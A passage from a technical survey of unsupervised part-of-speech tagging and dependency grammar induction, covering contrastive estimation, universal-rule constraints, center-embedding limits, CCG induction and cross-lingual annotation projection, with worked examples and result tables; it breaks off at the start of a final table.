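One example uses the sentence "dogs chase cats" and the one-swap neighborhood. A dictionary allows *dogs* and *cats* only as nouns and *chase* only as a verb. The model starts a sentence with a noun (probability 0.8) or a verb (0.2). It follows a noun with a verb (0.5), another noun (0.1) or the end of the sentence (0.4), and it follows a verb with a noun (0.7) or the end (0.3).

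| Sentence | Tags | Product of transitions | Share of the neighborhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| dogs chase cats | noun, verb, noun | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.1120 | 0.864 |
| chase dogs cats | verb, noun, noun | 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.0056 | 0.043 |
| dogs cats chase | noun, noun, verb | 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.0120 | 0.093 |

All three sentences have the same words with the same tags, so the emission weights multiply every score by the same number and cancel out. A model that put all the words in one class would give each order a share of one third, however well it matched the word frequencies. To do better, a model needs classes that predict word order.

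Training changes each feature's weight in proportion to its expected count in the original minus its expected count in the neighborhood. The noun–noun transition doesn't occur in the original, and its expected count in the neighborhood is 0.043 + 0.093 = 0.136, so its weight goes down. The verb–noun transition occurs once in the original and 0.907 times on average in the neighborhood, so its weight goes up.

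The deletion neighborhood works less well. Deleting one word from "dogs chase cats" gives "chase cats", "dogs cats" and "dogs chase", and only the second is clearly bad English. With all emission weights equal to one, the original scores 0.112 and the other three add up to 0.208, so the original's share is 0.35. Multiplying every emission weight by ten raises that share to 0.84, because the original's score grows a thousandfold and the others' a hundredfold, but the model has learned only to give longer sentences higher scores.

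### Tagging with a shrinking dictionary

Smith and Eisner trained taggers on *Wall Street Journal* text with a full tag dictionary, which allowed an average of 2.3 tags per word of text. The table shows accuracy on ambiguous words. For each method, they chose the amount of smoothing that did best on that method's own objective, measured on 5,000 untagged words.

| Training objective | 12,000 words of text | 96,000 words of text |
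|---|---|---|
| Likelihood (EM) | 49.5 | 60.9 |
| One swap | 72.7 | 74.7 |
| Deletion or swap | 70.8 | 75.2 |
| Same length | 74.9 | 78.9 |
| One deletion | 55.4 | 59.9 |
| Stretch deleted | 53.0 | 57.3 |
| Random choice among permitted tags | 35.2 | 35.1 |

In Smith and Eisner's earlier work, EM had reached only 66.6 percent, even with 1.1 million words. The deletion neighborhoods did about as badly as EM. Smith and Eisner explained that removing a word often does little damage to a sentence, and that a model can account for the presence of every word without using the familiar parts of speech.

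The good result for the same-length neighborhood is puzzling, because this objective is very close to the likelihood. It maximizes the probability of each sentence relative to all sentences of the same length. Some of the gain over EM must therefore have come from something other than contrast with ungrammatical sentences, perhaps differences in smoothing or search. The advantage disappeared when Smith and Eisner let rare words take any tag. The next table gives accuracy on all words, with 24,000 words of text and 17 coarse tags.

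| Words the dictionary covers | EM | Same length | One swap | Same length, with spelling | One swap, with spelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 78.0 | 87.8 | 90.4 | 87.1 | 88.7 |
| Those in the first 500 sentences | 77.2 | 68.1 | 80.8 | 76.9 | 88.1 |
| Those occurring at least 2 times | 70.1 | 65.3 | 77.0 | 73.3 | 78.7 |
| At least 3 times | 66.5 | 62.8 | 71.7 | 73.2 | 78.4 |

With the smaller dictionaries, the same-length objective did worse than EM. Smith and Eisner suspected that the model was using tags to capture how often words occur, which this objective rewards. They found that the same-length model tagged less accurately than the one-swap model but matched the annotators' distribution of words within each tag more closely for the ten tags that cover 95.6 percent of the text.

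Spelling features (suffixes, capital letters, hyphens and digits) made up for much of the missing dictionary. The EM tagger had no such features, so the last column overstates what the objective alone contributed. Using the contrastive objective to choose the amount of smoothing also worked poorly. With the smallest dictionary, the one-swap model with spelling features could have reached 89.5 percent, 11 points more than it did, if Smith and Eisner had used gold tags to choose the smoothing.

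### Grammar induction depends on the neighborhood

In *Guiding Unsupervised Grammar Induction Using Contrastive Estimation*, Smith and Eisner treat matching a treebank as one task among several. A grammar that is good for restoring punctuation or recognizing speech might look strange to a linguist. They propose choosing the neighborhood to suit the task.

Smith tested this on the DMV with English sentences of at most ten words, represented as treebank tags. The table shows attachment accuracy without smoothing from three starting points: all weights set to zero, Klein and Manning's harmonic start, and one Smith calls "Local".

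| Training objective | Zero | Harmonic | Local |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood (EM) | 22.7 | 41.7 | 22.8 |
| One deletion | 18.3 | 39.7 | 38.3 |
| One swap | 39.6 | 39.8 | 28.9 |
| Deletion or swap | 35.8 | 48.6 | 57.6 |
| Same length | 34.9 | 45.5 | 37.6 |
| Several swaps that do not overlap | 42.4 | 44.7 | 38.6 |
| Stretch deleted | 18.9 | 25.6 | 21.0 |

The best result, 57.6 percent, is 16 points above EM's best. But it depended on the right combination of neighborhood and starting point, which Smith identified using 531 annotated sentences. When he instead chose the starting point and the smoothing with the contrastive objective on unannotated sentences, the same neighborhood got 47.3 percent, compared with 41.6 for EM.

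EM always had the highest likelihood on held-out sentences, even though the best contrastive models were more accurate. Its log-likelihood was −23.76, compared with −25.38 for the most accurate model. When Smith continued training that model with EM, its likelihood rose slightly but its accuracy fell from 57.6 to 55.3 percent. EM did improve some of the poor contrastive models, such as the one-deletion model, whose accuracy rose from 39.7 to 48.8 percent.

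Contrastive estimation can get stuck in local optima, as EM can. From 100 random starting points, Smith got models with nearly equal values of the contrastive objective but very different accuracies. Training didn't always make a random model more accurate, though it improved all three of his deliberately chosen starts. Chen, Dyer and colleagues (2011) nevertheless turned to contrastive estimation because they found that simple likelihood training suffered severely from local optima when inducing tags for two languages at once from parallel text.

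### Reconstructing the words from their tags

Good tags might also be those from which one can recover the sentence. Ammar, Dyer and Smith (2014), in *Conditional Random Field Autoencoders for Unsupervised Structured Prediction*, built a model with two parts. The encoder predicts tags y from the whole sentence x, using features such as the suffixes of neighboring words. The decoder then generates a copy x̂ of the sentence, each word from its own tag alone. Training maximizes

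P(x̂ | x) = Σ_y P(y | x) · ∏ᵢ P(x̂ᵢ | yᵢ)

The encoder can use any features of the sentence x with little extra computation, because the model never has to generate x itself. Most words are too rare for reliable estimates, so Ammar and colleagues had the decoder reproduce each word's cluster instead of the exact word. There were 100 clusters, found by the method of Brown and colleagues.

They tested the model with 12 classes on Arabic, Basque, Danish, Greek, Hungarian, Italian and Turkish. The comparison included a plain HMM and Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues' HMM, which computes its emission probabilities from spelling features. The last column is V-measure, an entropy-based score that is higher when each class contains a single gold tag and each gold tag stays within a single class. The averages come from Stratos, who collected the published scores.

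| Model | Many-to-one accuracy | V-measure |
|---|---|---|
| Plain HMM trained by EM | 44.7 | 10.8 |
| HMM with spelling features | 62.3 | 38.8 |
| Reconstruction model | 62.8 | 43.5 |

The HMM with spelling features also maximizes likelihood, and it accounts for nearly all the improvement in many-to-one accuracy. The reconstruction objective, its richer features and its clusters together added half a point to many-to-one accuracy and about five points to V-measure.

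Reconstruction alone carries no information about syntax. Suppose the encoder could assign any single fixed tag to each vocabulary word. The best average log-probability of a reconstructed word would then be H(y) − H(x̂), the entropy of the tags minus the entropy of the targets. Only H(y) depends on the tags, so the best tags would be those closest to equal in frequency, whatever words they contained.

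In the earlier corpus of "the dog", "a cat", "wow" and "soon", the annotator's tags have an entropy of 1.50 bits per word, and so does the grouping that puts *the* with *cat* and *a* with *dog*. Reconstruction can't distinguish the two, although the annotator's tags had a far higher likelihood. In the model of Ammar and colleagues, the knowledge of syntax has to come from the encoder's features and from the clusters, which Brown's method had built from neighboring words.

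### Information shared by a word and its context

Stratos's tagger brings the context into the objective itself. With q for the part that guesses a label from the word and p for the part that guesses it from the context, training maximizes

J = H(Z) − H(q, p)

where H(Z) is the entropy of the labels that q assigns over the whole corpus, and H(q, p) is the cross-entropy, the average number of bits that p needs to predict q's labels. Stratos shows that J can never exceed the mutual information between the label and the context.

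Suppose there are two equally common labels, so that H(Z) is one bit. If the context always gives the right label a probability of 0.9, the cross-entropy is 0.15 bits and J is 0.85. If the labels have nothing to do with the context, the cross-entropy is one bit and J is zero.

The tagger also beat EM outside English. On ten languages with 12 tags, it averaged 71.4 percent many-to-one accuracy, compared with 54.0 for the EM-trained HMM. On the seven languages in the previous table, it averaged 67.9 percent, with a V-measure of 50.4. Stratos tuned the settings on annotated English text and kept them fixed for the other languages. On the English treebank, too, better features closed most of the gap for a likelihood-trained model. The HMM with spelling features got 74.9 percent, and Stratos's tagger averaged 78.1.

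The objective assumes that a part of speech is what a word has in common with the words around it, and accuracy depended on how many of those words Stratos included. His best model scored 80.1 percent with two words on each side and 75.9 percent with one or three. Starting from word vectors trained on a very large corpus lowered accuracy to 67.6 percent. Those vectors placed *made* close to *making* and *brought*, but also to *that* and *they*.

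The entropy term can make Stratos's tagger split common tags and merge rare ones, as EM does. The final tagger also labels each word by q alone, so *run* gets the same tag everywhere. Using the context to choose the label didn't help.

### Subtrees that can be left out

Deleting words failed as a way to produce ungrammatical sentences because so many shortened sentences are still grammatical. In 2012, David Mareček and Zdeněk Žabokrtský used this fact as evidence for dependency trees. They called a sequence of words reducible if the sentence remains grammatical without it, and favored trees in which reducible sequences form complete subtrees. A program can't judge grammaticality directly, so they checked whether the shortened sentence occurred elsewhere in a large corpus.

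The method assumes that dependents are optional and heads are not. In "Factory payrolls fell in September", one can remove *Factory* or *in September*, which are both complete subtrees, but not *fell*, the head of the sentence. The method helps least with dependents that grammar requires. *September* depends on *in*, but "Factory payrolls fell in" is incomplete. The subject *Factory payrolls* is also a complete subtree, but English doesn't allow it to be left out. The corpus check is also weakest for long sentences, since what remains after a deletion is unlikely to occur anywhere else.

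## How much do a few universal rules of grammar add?

The objectives in the previous section bring in grammar indirectly, through the choice of neighborhood or the assumption that dependents can be left out. A researcher can also write down which kinds of words depend on which, and require most of the learner's links to agree with the list. In 2010, Naseem, Chen and colleagues, in *Using Universal Linguistic Knowledge to Guide Grammar Induction*, did this with 13 rules that they expected to hold in any language:

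- The root of a sentence is a verb or an auxiliary.
- A verb takes nouns, pronouns, adverbs and other verbs as dependents.
- An auxiliary takes a verb.
- A noun takes adjectives, articles, numerals and other nouns.
- A preposition takes a noun.
- An adjective takes an adverb.

The rules don't specify word order, so the model has to learn from the text whether adjectives come before or after nouns. They refer to parts of speech by name, so the input text needs coarse gold tags. The model resembles the DMV, but it also generates the words and distinguishes a head's first, second and later dependents on each side. An optional component splits each tag into finer classes learned from the text.

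### The constraint in training

Every language has links that break the rules, so Naseem and colleagues require only that at least 80 percent of links follow the rules in expectation, with every possible tree weighted by its probability. They set one threshold for all 13 rules together because the frequency of each rule varies a lot between languages.

They train the model with variational Bayes, using a product q(θ) · q(z) for the parameters θ and trees z. The log-likelihood then splits into two parts:

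log P(x) = KL(q(θ, z) ‖ P(θ, z | x)) + F

KL is never negative, so F is a lower bound on the log-likelihood, and training raises F. The constraint limits which distributions q(z) the learner may use. Each round has three steps:

1. Compute q′(z), the distribution over trees that ordinary variational Bayes would use.
2. Replace it with the closest distribution that meets the threshold, q(z) ∝ q′(z) · exp(λ · r(z)), where r(z) is the number of rule-following links and λ is at least zero. A gradient search finds λ.
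3. Update q(θ) from the expected counts under q(z).

This is the posterior regularization that Graça and colleagues used for tags. Step 2 multiplies the weight of every rule-following link by e^λ, so the usual algorithms for summing over trees still work. If q′(z) already meets the threshold, λ is zero and step 2 leaves q′(z) unchanged.

Suppose a corpus contains only the sentence "the dog barked", tagged article, noun, verb, and only two trees have appreciable probability. Suppose also that the unconstrained model gives more probability to the tree that makes the article the head of the noun, as the DMV often did in English.

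| Tree | Links | Links that follow a rule | Probability without the constraint | Probability with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article heads noun | ROOT → *barked*, *barked* → *the*, *the* → *dog* | 1 of 3 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Noun heads article | ROOT → *barked*, *barked* → *dog*, *dog* → *the* | 3 of 3 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Without the constraint, the expected share of rule-following links is 0.8 × 1/3 + 0.2 × 1, or 47 percent. For the share to reach 80 percent, the article-headed tree's probability must fall from 0.8 to at most 0.3. The noun-headed tree has two more rule-following links, so the multiplier e^λ applies to its odds twice. Raising those odds from 1:4 to 7:3 takes a multiplier of about 3.06.

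Refitting a DMV to these counts by simple division gives the noun-headed tree a probability of 0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³) = 0.93 in the next round, which meets the threshold without reweighting. Without the constraint, the same step would have given the article-headed tree 0.98. Once training has settled on either grammar, that grammar gives the sentence a probability of one, so likelihood gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

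In a real corpus, one λ applies to all sentences. If the model gives the article-headed tree a probability of 0.99 in some sentence, a multiplier of 3.06 lowers it only to 0.91, so strong evidence from the text can still override the rules. Unlike a fixed prior, the constraint keeps its influence as the corpus grows, because it applies to the proportion of links that follow the rules.

### What the rules added

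Naseem and colleagues tested the model on six Indo-European languages, using sentences of at most ten words. The table shows attachment accuracy. The DMV figures come from earlier work by Taylor Berg-Kirkpatrick and Dan Klein.

| Language | DMV, no rules | With rules | With rules and split tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 47.1 | 71.5 | 71.9 |
| Danish | 33.5 | 48.8 | 51.9 |
| Portuguese | 38.5 | 54.0 | 71.5 |
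| Slovene | 38.5 | 50.6 | 50.9 |
| Spanish | 28.0 | 64.8 | 67.2 |
| Swedish | 45.3 | 63.3 | 62.1 |

With the rules but without splitting the tags, the model was on average 20 points more accurate than the DMV. Splitting the tags added 3.7 points, but most of that came from Portuguese, and the other five languages gained an average of one point.

Naseem and colleagues tested their model without the rules only on English, where it scored 24.9 percent. The rules added 47 points, but this overstates their value, because the model without them did worse than attaching every word to its neighbor, which gets about a third of the links right. With split tags and a random start, the model had little chance of learning anything without help. The rules also made accuracy depend less on the starting point. Over five random starts, the standard deviation of English accuracy was 0.3 points with the rules,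 compared with 8.0 for the DMV, though it was still 5.5 for Slovene.

For English, the comparison also included a short rule-based procedure by the parsing researcher Michael Collins that builds a complete tree without any learning. It finds the simple noun phrases, makes the first verb or modal the root, and attaches the remaining words by position.

| Method | Up to 10 words | Up to 20 words |
|---|---|---|
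| Model without rules | 24.9 | 24.4 |
| Model with the universal rules | 71.9 | 50.4 |
| Collins's procedure alone | 70.0 | 62.6 |
| Model with Collins's rules as the constraint | 73.8 | 66.1 |

On short sentences, learning from text under the universal rules was barely better than a hand-written English parser, and on longer ones it was 12 points worse. But learning from text added three to four points when the constraint used Collins's own rules.

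### Which rules mattered, and how strictly

Naseem and colleagues removed the rules one at a time in English and Spanish. The table shows the rules whose removal hurt most and the share of gold links that follow each one. A dash means the rule was not among the four most important for that language.

| Rule removed | English: points lost | English: share of links (percent) | Spanish: points lost | Spanish: share of links (percent) |
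|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preposition → noun | 10.9 | 5.1 | 13.8 | 8.2 |
| Verb → noun | 10.5 | 14.8 | 5.4 | 12.9 |
| Noun → noun | 7.5 | 10.7 | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| Noun → article | 7.2 | 8.5 | – | – |
| Root → verb | – | – | 1.8 | 12.3 |

Removing the preposition rule lowered accuracy by far more than the share of links the rule covers. Naseem and colleagues concluded that some rules are harder to learn from text than others. The choice of rules may also explain part of the loss. No rule has a preposition as a dependent, so in "fell in September" the link from *fell* to *in* never counts toward the threshold. With the preposition rule, the correct analysis has one link that counts, *in* → *September*. An analysis that gets both links wrong, with *September* depending on *fell* and *in* depending on *September*, also has one. Without the preposition rule, only the wrong analysis has a link that counts,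 so the constraint pushes the learner toward it.

In English, thresholds between 75 and 90 percent gave accuracies within 2.5 points of each other, with a slight peak at 80. The same was true of the average over all six languages, although the researchers had chosen 80 percent using English alone. In the gold trees, only 70 percent of English links and an average of 63 percent across the six languages follow the rules, so the best threshold was higher than the true share. Setting each language's threshold to its true share gave lower accuracy than 80 percent did.

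### Targets for particular pairs of tags

A year earlier, Druck, Mann and McCallum, in *Semi-supervised Learning of Dependency Parsers using Generalized Expectation Criteria*, had set a separate target for each rule. One of their constraints says that when a personal pronoun stands to the left of a past-tense verb, the verb is the pronoun's head with probability 0.75. Their parser scores each possible link by a weighted sum of features and models only the probability of a tree given the sentence, so the text has no likelihood to maximize. Training instead maximizes

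− Σ over constraints (target − model's expected value)²

plus a term that keeps the weights small. If the target is 0.75 and the model currently expects 0.35, the penalty is 0.16. To reduce it, training changes the weight of every feature that tends to occur together with the constrained link, including features that no constraint mentions, such as distance or the surrounding tags. With the same constraints, a parser that had these extra features did much better than one that used only the two tags and the direction.

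On English sentences of at most ten words, 20 constraints gave 61.3 percent accuracy and 30 gave 67.0, compared with 57.6 for Smith's best contrastive model. But Druck and colleagues used the treebank's trees to select these constraints and estimate their targets. When they took 14 constraints from a published list of typical phrases and guessed the targets themselves, accuracy was 53.8 percent, and six more constraints raised it to 57.7.

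They also measured how many annotated sentences such constraints could replace. On Spanish sentences of up to 60 words, a parser trained with constraints drawn from the gold trees reached 66.9 percent accuracy, about the same as when it was trained on 20 to 40 parsed sentences. Druck and colleagues argued that even a small treebank is expensive, because much of the work of building one goes into writing guidelines and training annotators for the first hundred sentences.

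Naseem and colleagues gave their model Druck's 20 constraints as rules, with one shared threshold instead of a target frequency for each. It scored 64.9 percent, against 61.3 percent for Druck's parser. This suggests that knowing which links to expect matters more than knowing exactly how often each occurs, though the two models also differ in other ways.

### A limit on center-embedding

*Using Left-corner Parsing to Encode Universal Structural Constraints in Grammar Induction* (Noji, Miyao and Johnson, 2016) used a fact about tree shapes that doesn't involve parts of speech. People have trouble understanding sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses, as in "The reporter who the senator who Mary met attacked ignored the president", and such center-embedding is rare across languages.

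A left-corner parser can detect center-embedding. The parser reads a sentence from left to right and keeps the unfinished parts of the tree on a stack. For a tree that branches only to the left or only to the right, the stack never holds more than one part. It needs a second when a phrase of two or more words has material from a larger phrase on both sides. Noji and colleagues ran EM for a version of the DMV inside such a parser and discarded every partial tree whose stack grew too deep, giving those trees no weight in the E-step. The best setting on English allowed one level of embedding, but did not count embedded phrases of up to three words, such as *the cat's* in "prepared the cat's dinner".

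They tested this on 25 languages from Universal Dependencies, a collection of treebanks that share one annotation scheme. All their models started from uniform probabilities except where noted in the table. During training, no model could give a dependent to a function word such as an article, which already ruled out the article as the head of the noun. The table shows average accuracy on sentences of up to 40 words.

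| Added bias | Any word can be the root | Root must be a noun or verb |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0 | 45.9 |
| Limit on center-embedding | 48.1 | 50.1 |
| Preference for short links | 48.5 | 48.2 |
| Harmonic start | 46.9 | 45.8 |

Naseem's model, with its 13 rules rewritten for the new scheme, averaged 50.2 percent. Together, the limit on center-embedding and the one fact about roots did as well on average as the full set of rules, and better in 13 of the 25 languages. Neither constraint helped reliably across languages. Without the root restriction, the limit raised accuracy from 45.6 to 69.0 percent in Bulgarian but lowered it from 48.6 to 38.7 percent in Arabic. Noji and colleagues found that the limit mostly helped the learner find phrases, while the root restriction may have helped it find basic links such as those from verbs to nouns.

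### Growing a grammar from nouns and verbs

Grammar induction with combinatory categorial grammar needs even less initial knowledge of grammar. Each word has a category that specifies what it combines with. N stands for a noun or noun phrase and S for a sentence. A word of category S\N, such as an intransitive verb, forms a sentence with an N on its left, and a word of category N/N, such as an English adjective, forms an N with another N on its right.

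*Simple Robust Grammar Induction with Combinatory Categorial Grammars* (Bisk and Hockenmaier, 2012) proposed a way to discover the categories from tagged text, and *An HDP Model for Inducing Combinatory Categorial Grammars* (Bisk and Hockenmaier, 2013) pairs it with a better probability model. The method starts with the knowledge that nouns are N, verbs are S, and conjunctions join things. Two rules then extend this knowledge. A word that is not an N or a conjunction may take a neighboring N as an argument, and any word may modify a neighbor that is an N, an S or itself a modifier.

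In "The man ate quickly", *man* starts as N and *ate* as S. After one round, *the* can be N/N, *ate* can be S\N and *quickly* can be S\S, which is enough for the correct analysis. But the same round also allows *man* to modify the verb and *ate* to modify the noun, and a further round adds more complex categories. The probability model chooses among the parses these categories permit, but a sentence containing a main verb must be parsed as an S.

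With gold tags, the 2013 system averaged 59.4 percent accuracy on ten corpora, on sentences of up to 15 words.

### Are the rules supervision?

All these methods apply their rules to tags that annotators assigned. In *Labeled Grammar Induction with Minimal Supervision*, Bisk, Christodoulopoulos and Hockenmaier (2015) called such tags a "very important, though unrealistic, inductive bias", since someone who needs an unsupervised parser is unlikely to have them. They replaced the gold tags with 49 automatically generated word clusters per language and labeled each cluster as noun, verb or other by a vote among its three most frequent words. They took the labels for these words, about 150 per language, from the gold tags to imitate a native speaker.

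Average accuracy on the same ten corpora fell from 59.4 to 38.4 percent. English dropped from 62.9 to 51.6 and Czech from 50.7 to 12.2. On sentences of all lengths, the system averaged 34.2 percent, compared with 31.8 for the best results from a shared task whose systems had no gold tags. It was ahead on six of the ten corpora. So a handful of seed rules worked without a tagged corpus in some languages, but most of the accuracy had depended on the tags.

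The rules can also reflect annotators' decisions about which word is the head. Naseem and colleagues regarded their rules as universal because the rules follow from the definitions of the parts of speech. But Universal Dependencies makes the noun the head of its preposition and the main verb the head of its auxiliary, so Noji and colleagues had to reverse both rules when they adapted the list. The preposition rule, whose removal had reduced accuracy the most in both English and Spanish, therefore depends on the annotation scheme. Nine of the 13 rules, including those for nouns with adjectives and articles, stayed the same.

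Before anyone had criticized universal rules as a form of supervision, Druck and colleagues argued that "unsupervised" parsers also depend on prior knowledge, which their developers put into starting points, neighborhoods and annealing schedules, where it is harder to see and adjust. Smith had tried ten annealing schedules with three starting points on short English sentences, and accuracy ranged from 32.5 to 66.7 percent across the combinations.

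## What can a second language supply in place of labels?

The universal rules that Naseem and colleagues used apply only to text that already has tags, and most languages have no tagged text. Many do have translations, such as parliamentary debates, United Nations documents or parts of the Bible. If one side of a translation is in English, a supervised English tagger or parser can analyze that side, and a program can copy the analysis to the other language word by word. This method is called annotation projection, and David Yarowsky and Grace Ngai introduced it for taggers in 2001. It still requires human annotation, but only in one of the two languages.

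### Copying tags along word alignments

In *Inducing Multilingual Text Analysis Tools via Robust Projection across Aligned Corpora*, Yarowsky, Ngai and Wicentowski matched words to their translations with an IBM statistical translation model, which learns word alignments from pairs of translated sentences. For French, they used Canadian parliamentary debates. They tagged the English side automatically and gave each French word the tag of the English word aligned with it.

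| English | French | Projected tags | Correct tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| The laws | Les lois | determiner, plural noun | determiner, plural noun |
| Laws | Les lois | plural noun, plural noun | determiner, plural noun |
| potatoes | pommes de terre | plural noun, plural noun, plural noun | plural noun, preposition, noun |

When *Les lois* is aligned with "The laws", each French word has its own English counterpart, and projecting the English tags gives the right result. About two thirds of the English words had such simple alignments. When the English is just "Laws", the aligner links both French words to it, so projection wrongly tags the article *Les* as a plural noun. The same error occurs with *de* and *terre* in *pommes de terre* ("potatoes").

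Direct projection tagged 76 percent of the French words correctly, counting only broad categories such as noun and verb. When the researchers corrected the alignments by hand, accuracy rose to 85 percent, so more than half of the errors had some other cause. An ordinary tagger trained on the projected tags reached 86 percent. Yarowsky and colleagues then changed the training in three ways:

1. Where one English word matched several French words, they marked each copied tag with its position in the group, and learned what each marked tag usually stands for. A "plural noun" in the first of two positions can then turn out to be an article.
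2. They raised the probability of each word's most frequent tag and lowered the others. *Achat* ("purchase") had received a noun tag 62 times and a verb tag 48 times, and the adjusted probability of a noun was 0.76.
3. They gave less weight to sentences with poor alignment scores, and to sentences whose projected tags disagreed with the words' usual tags.

The resulting tagger was 96 percent accurate, compared with 97 percent for one trained on hand-tagged French. On separate French text, the two scored 94 and 98 percent. Like the tag-sparsity penalties, the second change favors few tags per word, but here the projected counts determine which tags are favored. This preference suits French, where 99.97 percent of the words in running text take one of their two most common broad tags.

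### Projected dictionaries and Wiktionary

One can pool the copied tags into a tag dictionary instead of training on each one separately. Das and Petrov (2011), in *Unsupervised Part-of-Speech Tagging with Bilingual Graph-Based Projections*, did this for eight European languages, with 12 coarse tags that exist in all of them. They used only high-confidence alignments, which left many words without a tag, and filled the gaps with a graph.

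Each foreign-language node in the graph is a word together with its left and right neighbors. It has links to the five nodes that are most similar to it in context and word ending. Nodes whose middle word has a trusted alignment keep the tags of the English words they align with. Every other node i repeatedly takes a weighted average of its neighbors' tag probabilities,

qᵢ(tag) = [ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · qⱼ(tag) + ν/12 ] / [ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ + ν ]

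where wᵢⱼ is the similarity of the two nodes. The constant ν is tiny and matters only if a node has no connection to any tagged node, in which case all 12 tags become equally likely.

The Italian word *fidanzato* ("fiancé") had no trusted alignment, but the graph connected "suo fidanzato ," with phrases such as "suo carattere ,", whose middle word aligned with the English noun *character*. A node whose two neighbors had weights of 2 and 1 and noun probabilities of 1.0 and 0.4, respectively, would get a noun probability of 0.8. Das and Petrov then averaged the tag probabilities over all the contexts of each word, dropped every tag below 0.2, and gave the remaining dictionary to an HMM with spelling features. They trained the HMM by maximum likelihood, restricting it to the tags in the dictionary.

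By late 2012, Wiktionary's volunteer-written dictionaries covered 170 languages. Shen Li, João Graça and Ben Taskar used these as tag dictionaries in 2012. Täckström, Das and colleagues (2013), in *Token and Type Constraints for Cross-Lingual Part-of-Speech Tagging*, combined them with projected tags. For each word in a sentence, they kept only the tags that Wiktionary lists, or all tags if the word was missing. If a trusted alignment projected one of those tags onto the word, they kept only that tag.

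The procedure can fail in two ways, both of which occur in a Swedish sentence meaning "The farming products must be pure and must not contain any additives". *Jordbruksprodukterna* ("the farming products") is not in Wiktionary, and its projected tag was adjective, which ruled out the correct tag, noun. *Några* ("any") is a determiner here, but Wiktionary lists it only as a pronoun, so even a correct projection would have had no effect.

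Their best model is a conditional random field, which scores tag sequences for a given sentence and does not generate the words. For each sentence, training maximizes

log [ Σ over taggings that fit both constraints of score(y) / Σ over taggings that fit the dictionary of score(y) ]

The model can improve this objective only by moving probability toward taggings that agree with the projected tags, because the objective does not include the likelihood of the text.

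The table shows average accuracy on the eight languages of Das and Petrov: Danish, Dutch, German, Greek, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Swedish.

| Method | Accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|
| HMM trained by EM, many-to-one | 66.7 |
| HMM with spelling features, many-to-one | 73.0 |
| Direct projection | 78.8 |
| Projected dictionary, without spreading tags through the graph | 81.3 |
| Projected dictionary, with spreading | 83.4 |
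| Wiktionary dictionary (Li, Graça and Taskar) | 84.8 |
| Wiktionary and projected tags together | 88.8 |
| HMM with a dictionary from the treebank | 93.7 |
| Supervised tagger | 96.6 |

Many-to-one scoring inflates the accuracy of the unsupervised taggers in the first two rows. Direct projection scores well below the 96 percent that Yarowsky and colleagues reported, but the version here left out most of their corrections and covered other languages. The graph may have helped mainly because translations were scarce. Täckström and colleagues had between one and five million sentence pairs per language and got 84.9 percent from a projected dictionary without the graph. They found that spreading tags helped only with small amounts of translated text.

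They also tested seven more languages. The average over all 15 was 84.5 percent, but only 64.1 for Turkish and 74.4 for Chinese. Projected tags alone averaged 76.9 percent. Adding a dictionary built from the same projections raised this only to 78.2, because the dictionary contained the alignments' systematic mistakes and could not correct them. Wiktionary's mistakes were different, so it could filter out many bad projections.

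English can supply only the distinctions that English tags make. Yarowsky and colleagues pointed out that it provides no information about grammatical gender, and suggested projecting from Czech to learn about case. Buys and Botha (2016), in *Cross-Lingual Morphological Tagging for Low-Resource Languages*, later extended the dictionary and projection constraints to detailed tags for languages with rich inflection. Many languages also lack millions of translated sentences. Agić, Hovy and Søgaard (2015), in *If all you have is a bit of the Bible*, pooled tags from several annotated languages to build taggers for languages such as Akawaio, Aukan and Cakchiquel, whose only resource is a translation of parts of the Bible.

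### Projecting trees

Noun phrases usually stay together in translation, even when their words change order. Yarowsky and colleagues used this to project noun phrase brackets from English to French, taking the longest stretch of French words aligned with each English noun phrase. The projected brackets had an F1 of 59 percent, counting any bracket that judges found acceptable as correct. The researchers then discarded the quarter of the sentences with the worst alignment scores, along with those whose brackets conflicted, and trained a bracketer on the rest, which reached 91 percent. The test set had only 40 sentences, and the judges agreed on 64 percent of the French brackets.

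Whole parse trees are harder to project. In *Bootstrapping parsers via syntactic projection across parallel texts*, Hwa, Resnik and colleagues (2005) projected parses from English, hoping to avoid the labor of building a treebank for each new language. They relied on the direct correspondence assumption, which is that if one English word depends on another, the translation of the first depends on the translation of the second. In "the red apples", *red* depends on *apples*, and in the French "les pommes rouges", *rouges* depends on *pommes*, although the word order is different.

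The assumption leaves gaps wherever the alignment isn't one-to-one. *Potatoes* is a single word in the English tree, so the tree provides no links among *pommes*, *de* and *terre*. A French article without an English counterpart gets no head. If the aligner matches a verb to the wrong word, every dependent of that verb gets the wrong head.

Ganchev, Gillenwater and Taskar (2009), in *Dependency Grammar Induction via Bitext Projection Constraints*, therefore dropped the requirement for a complete projected tree. They used posterior regularization, the method behind Naseem's constraint, to make the parser reproduce a set share of the projected links in expectation. If a sentence has ten projected links and the required share is 80 percent, the parser's trees must contain at least eight of them on average. The parser can reject the other two if the text gives evidence against them, and it must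 attach unaligned words using the text alone. Some versions also had language-specific rules for auxiliary verbs, whose analysis differs between treebanks.

Without those rules, the method found 70.6 percent of the links in Spanish sentences of up to ten words, and 67.8 percent in Bulgarian. Naseem's model with universal rules had scored 67.2 percent on Spanish. Ganchev and colleagues found that their parsers consistently beat unsupervised ones and could beat supervised parsers that had little training data.

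### Parsers that ignore the words

Parsers rely heavily on tags. In *Multi-Source Transfer of Delexicalized Dependency Parsers*, McDonald, Petrov and Hall (2011) trained an English parser that got 89.3 percent of links right, and another without access to the words that got 82.5 percent. If every language uses the same 12 tags, such a "delexicalized" parser can run on Greek or Portuguese without translated text. Given the tags verb, noun, adjective, determiner, it attaches the adjective and the determiner to the noun, although English noun phrases rarely have that order.

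McDonald and colleagues then adapted the parser to each language with translations:

1. They parsed untreated sentences of the new language with the tag-only parser, and trained a second parser, which could also use words, on the output.
2. For each translated sentence, they parsed the English side and listed the second parser's best trees for the other side.
3. They picked the tree that agreed best with the English one. A link between aligned words scored +1 if both trees had it and −1 if only one did.
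4. They updated the parser toward the chosen tree.

The table gives average attachment accuracy on sentences of all lengths, for the same eight languages. The projected tags come from the tagger of Das and Petrov, so the scores in the last column use no annotation in the language being parsed.

| Parser | Gold tags | Projected tags |
|---|---|---|
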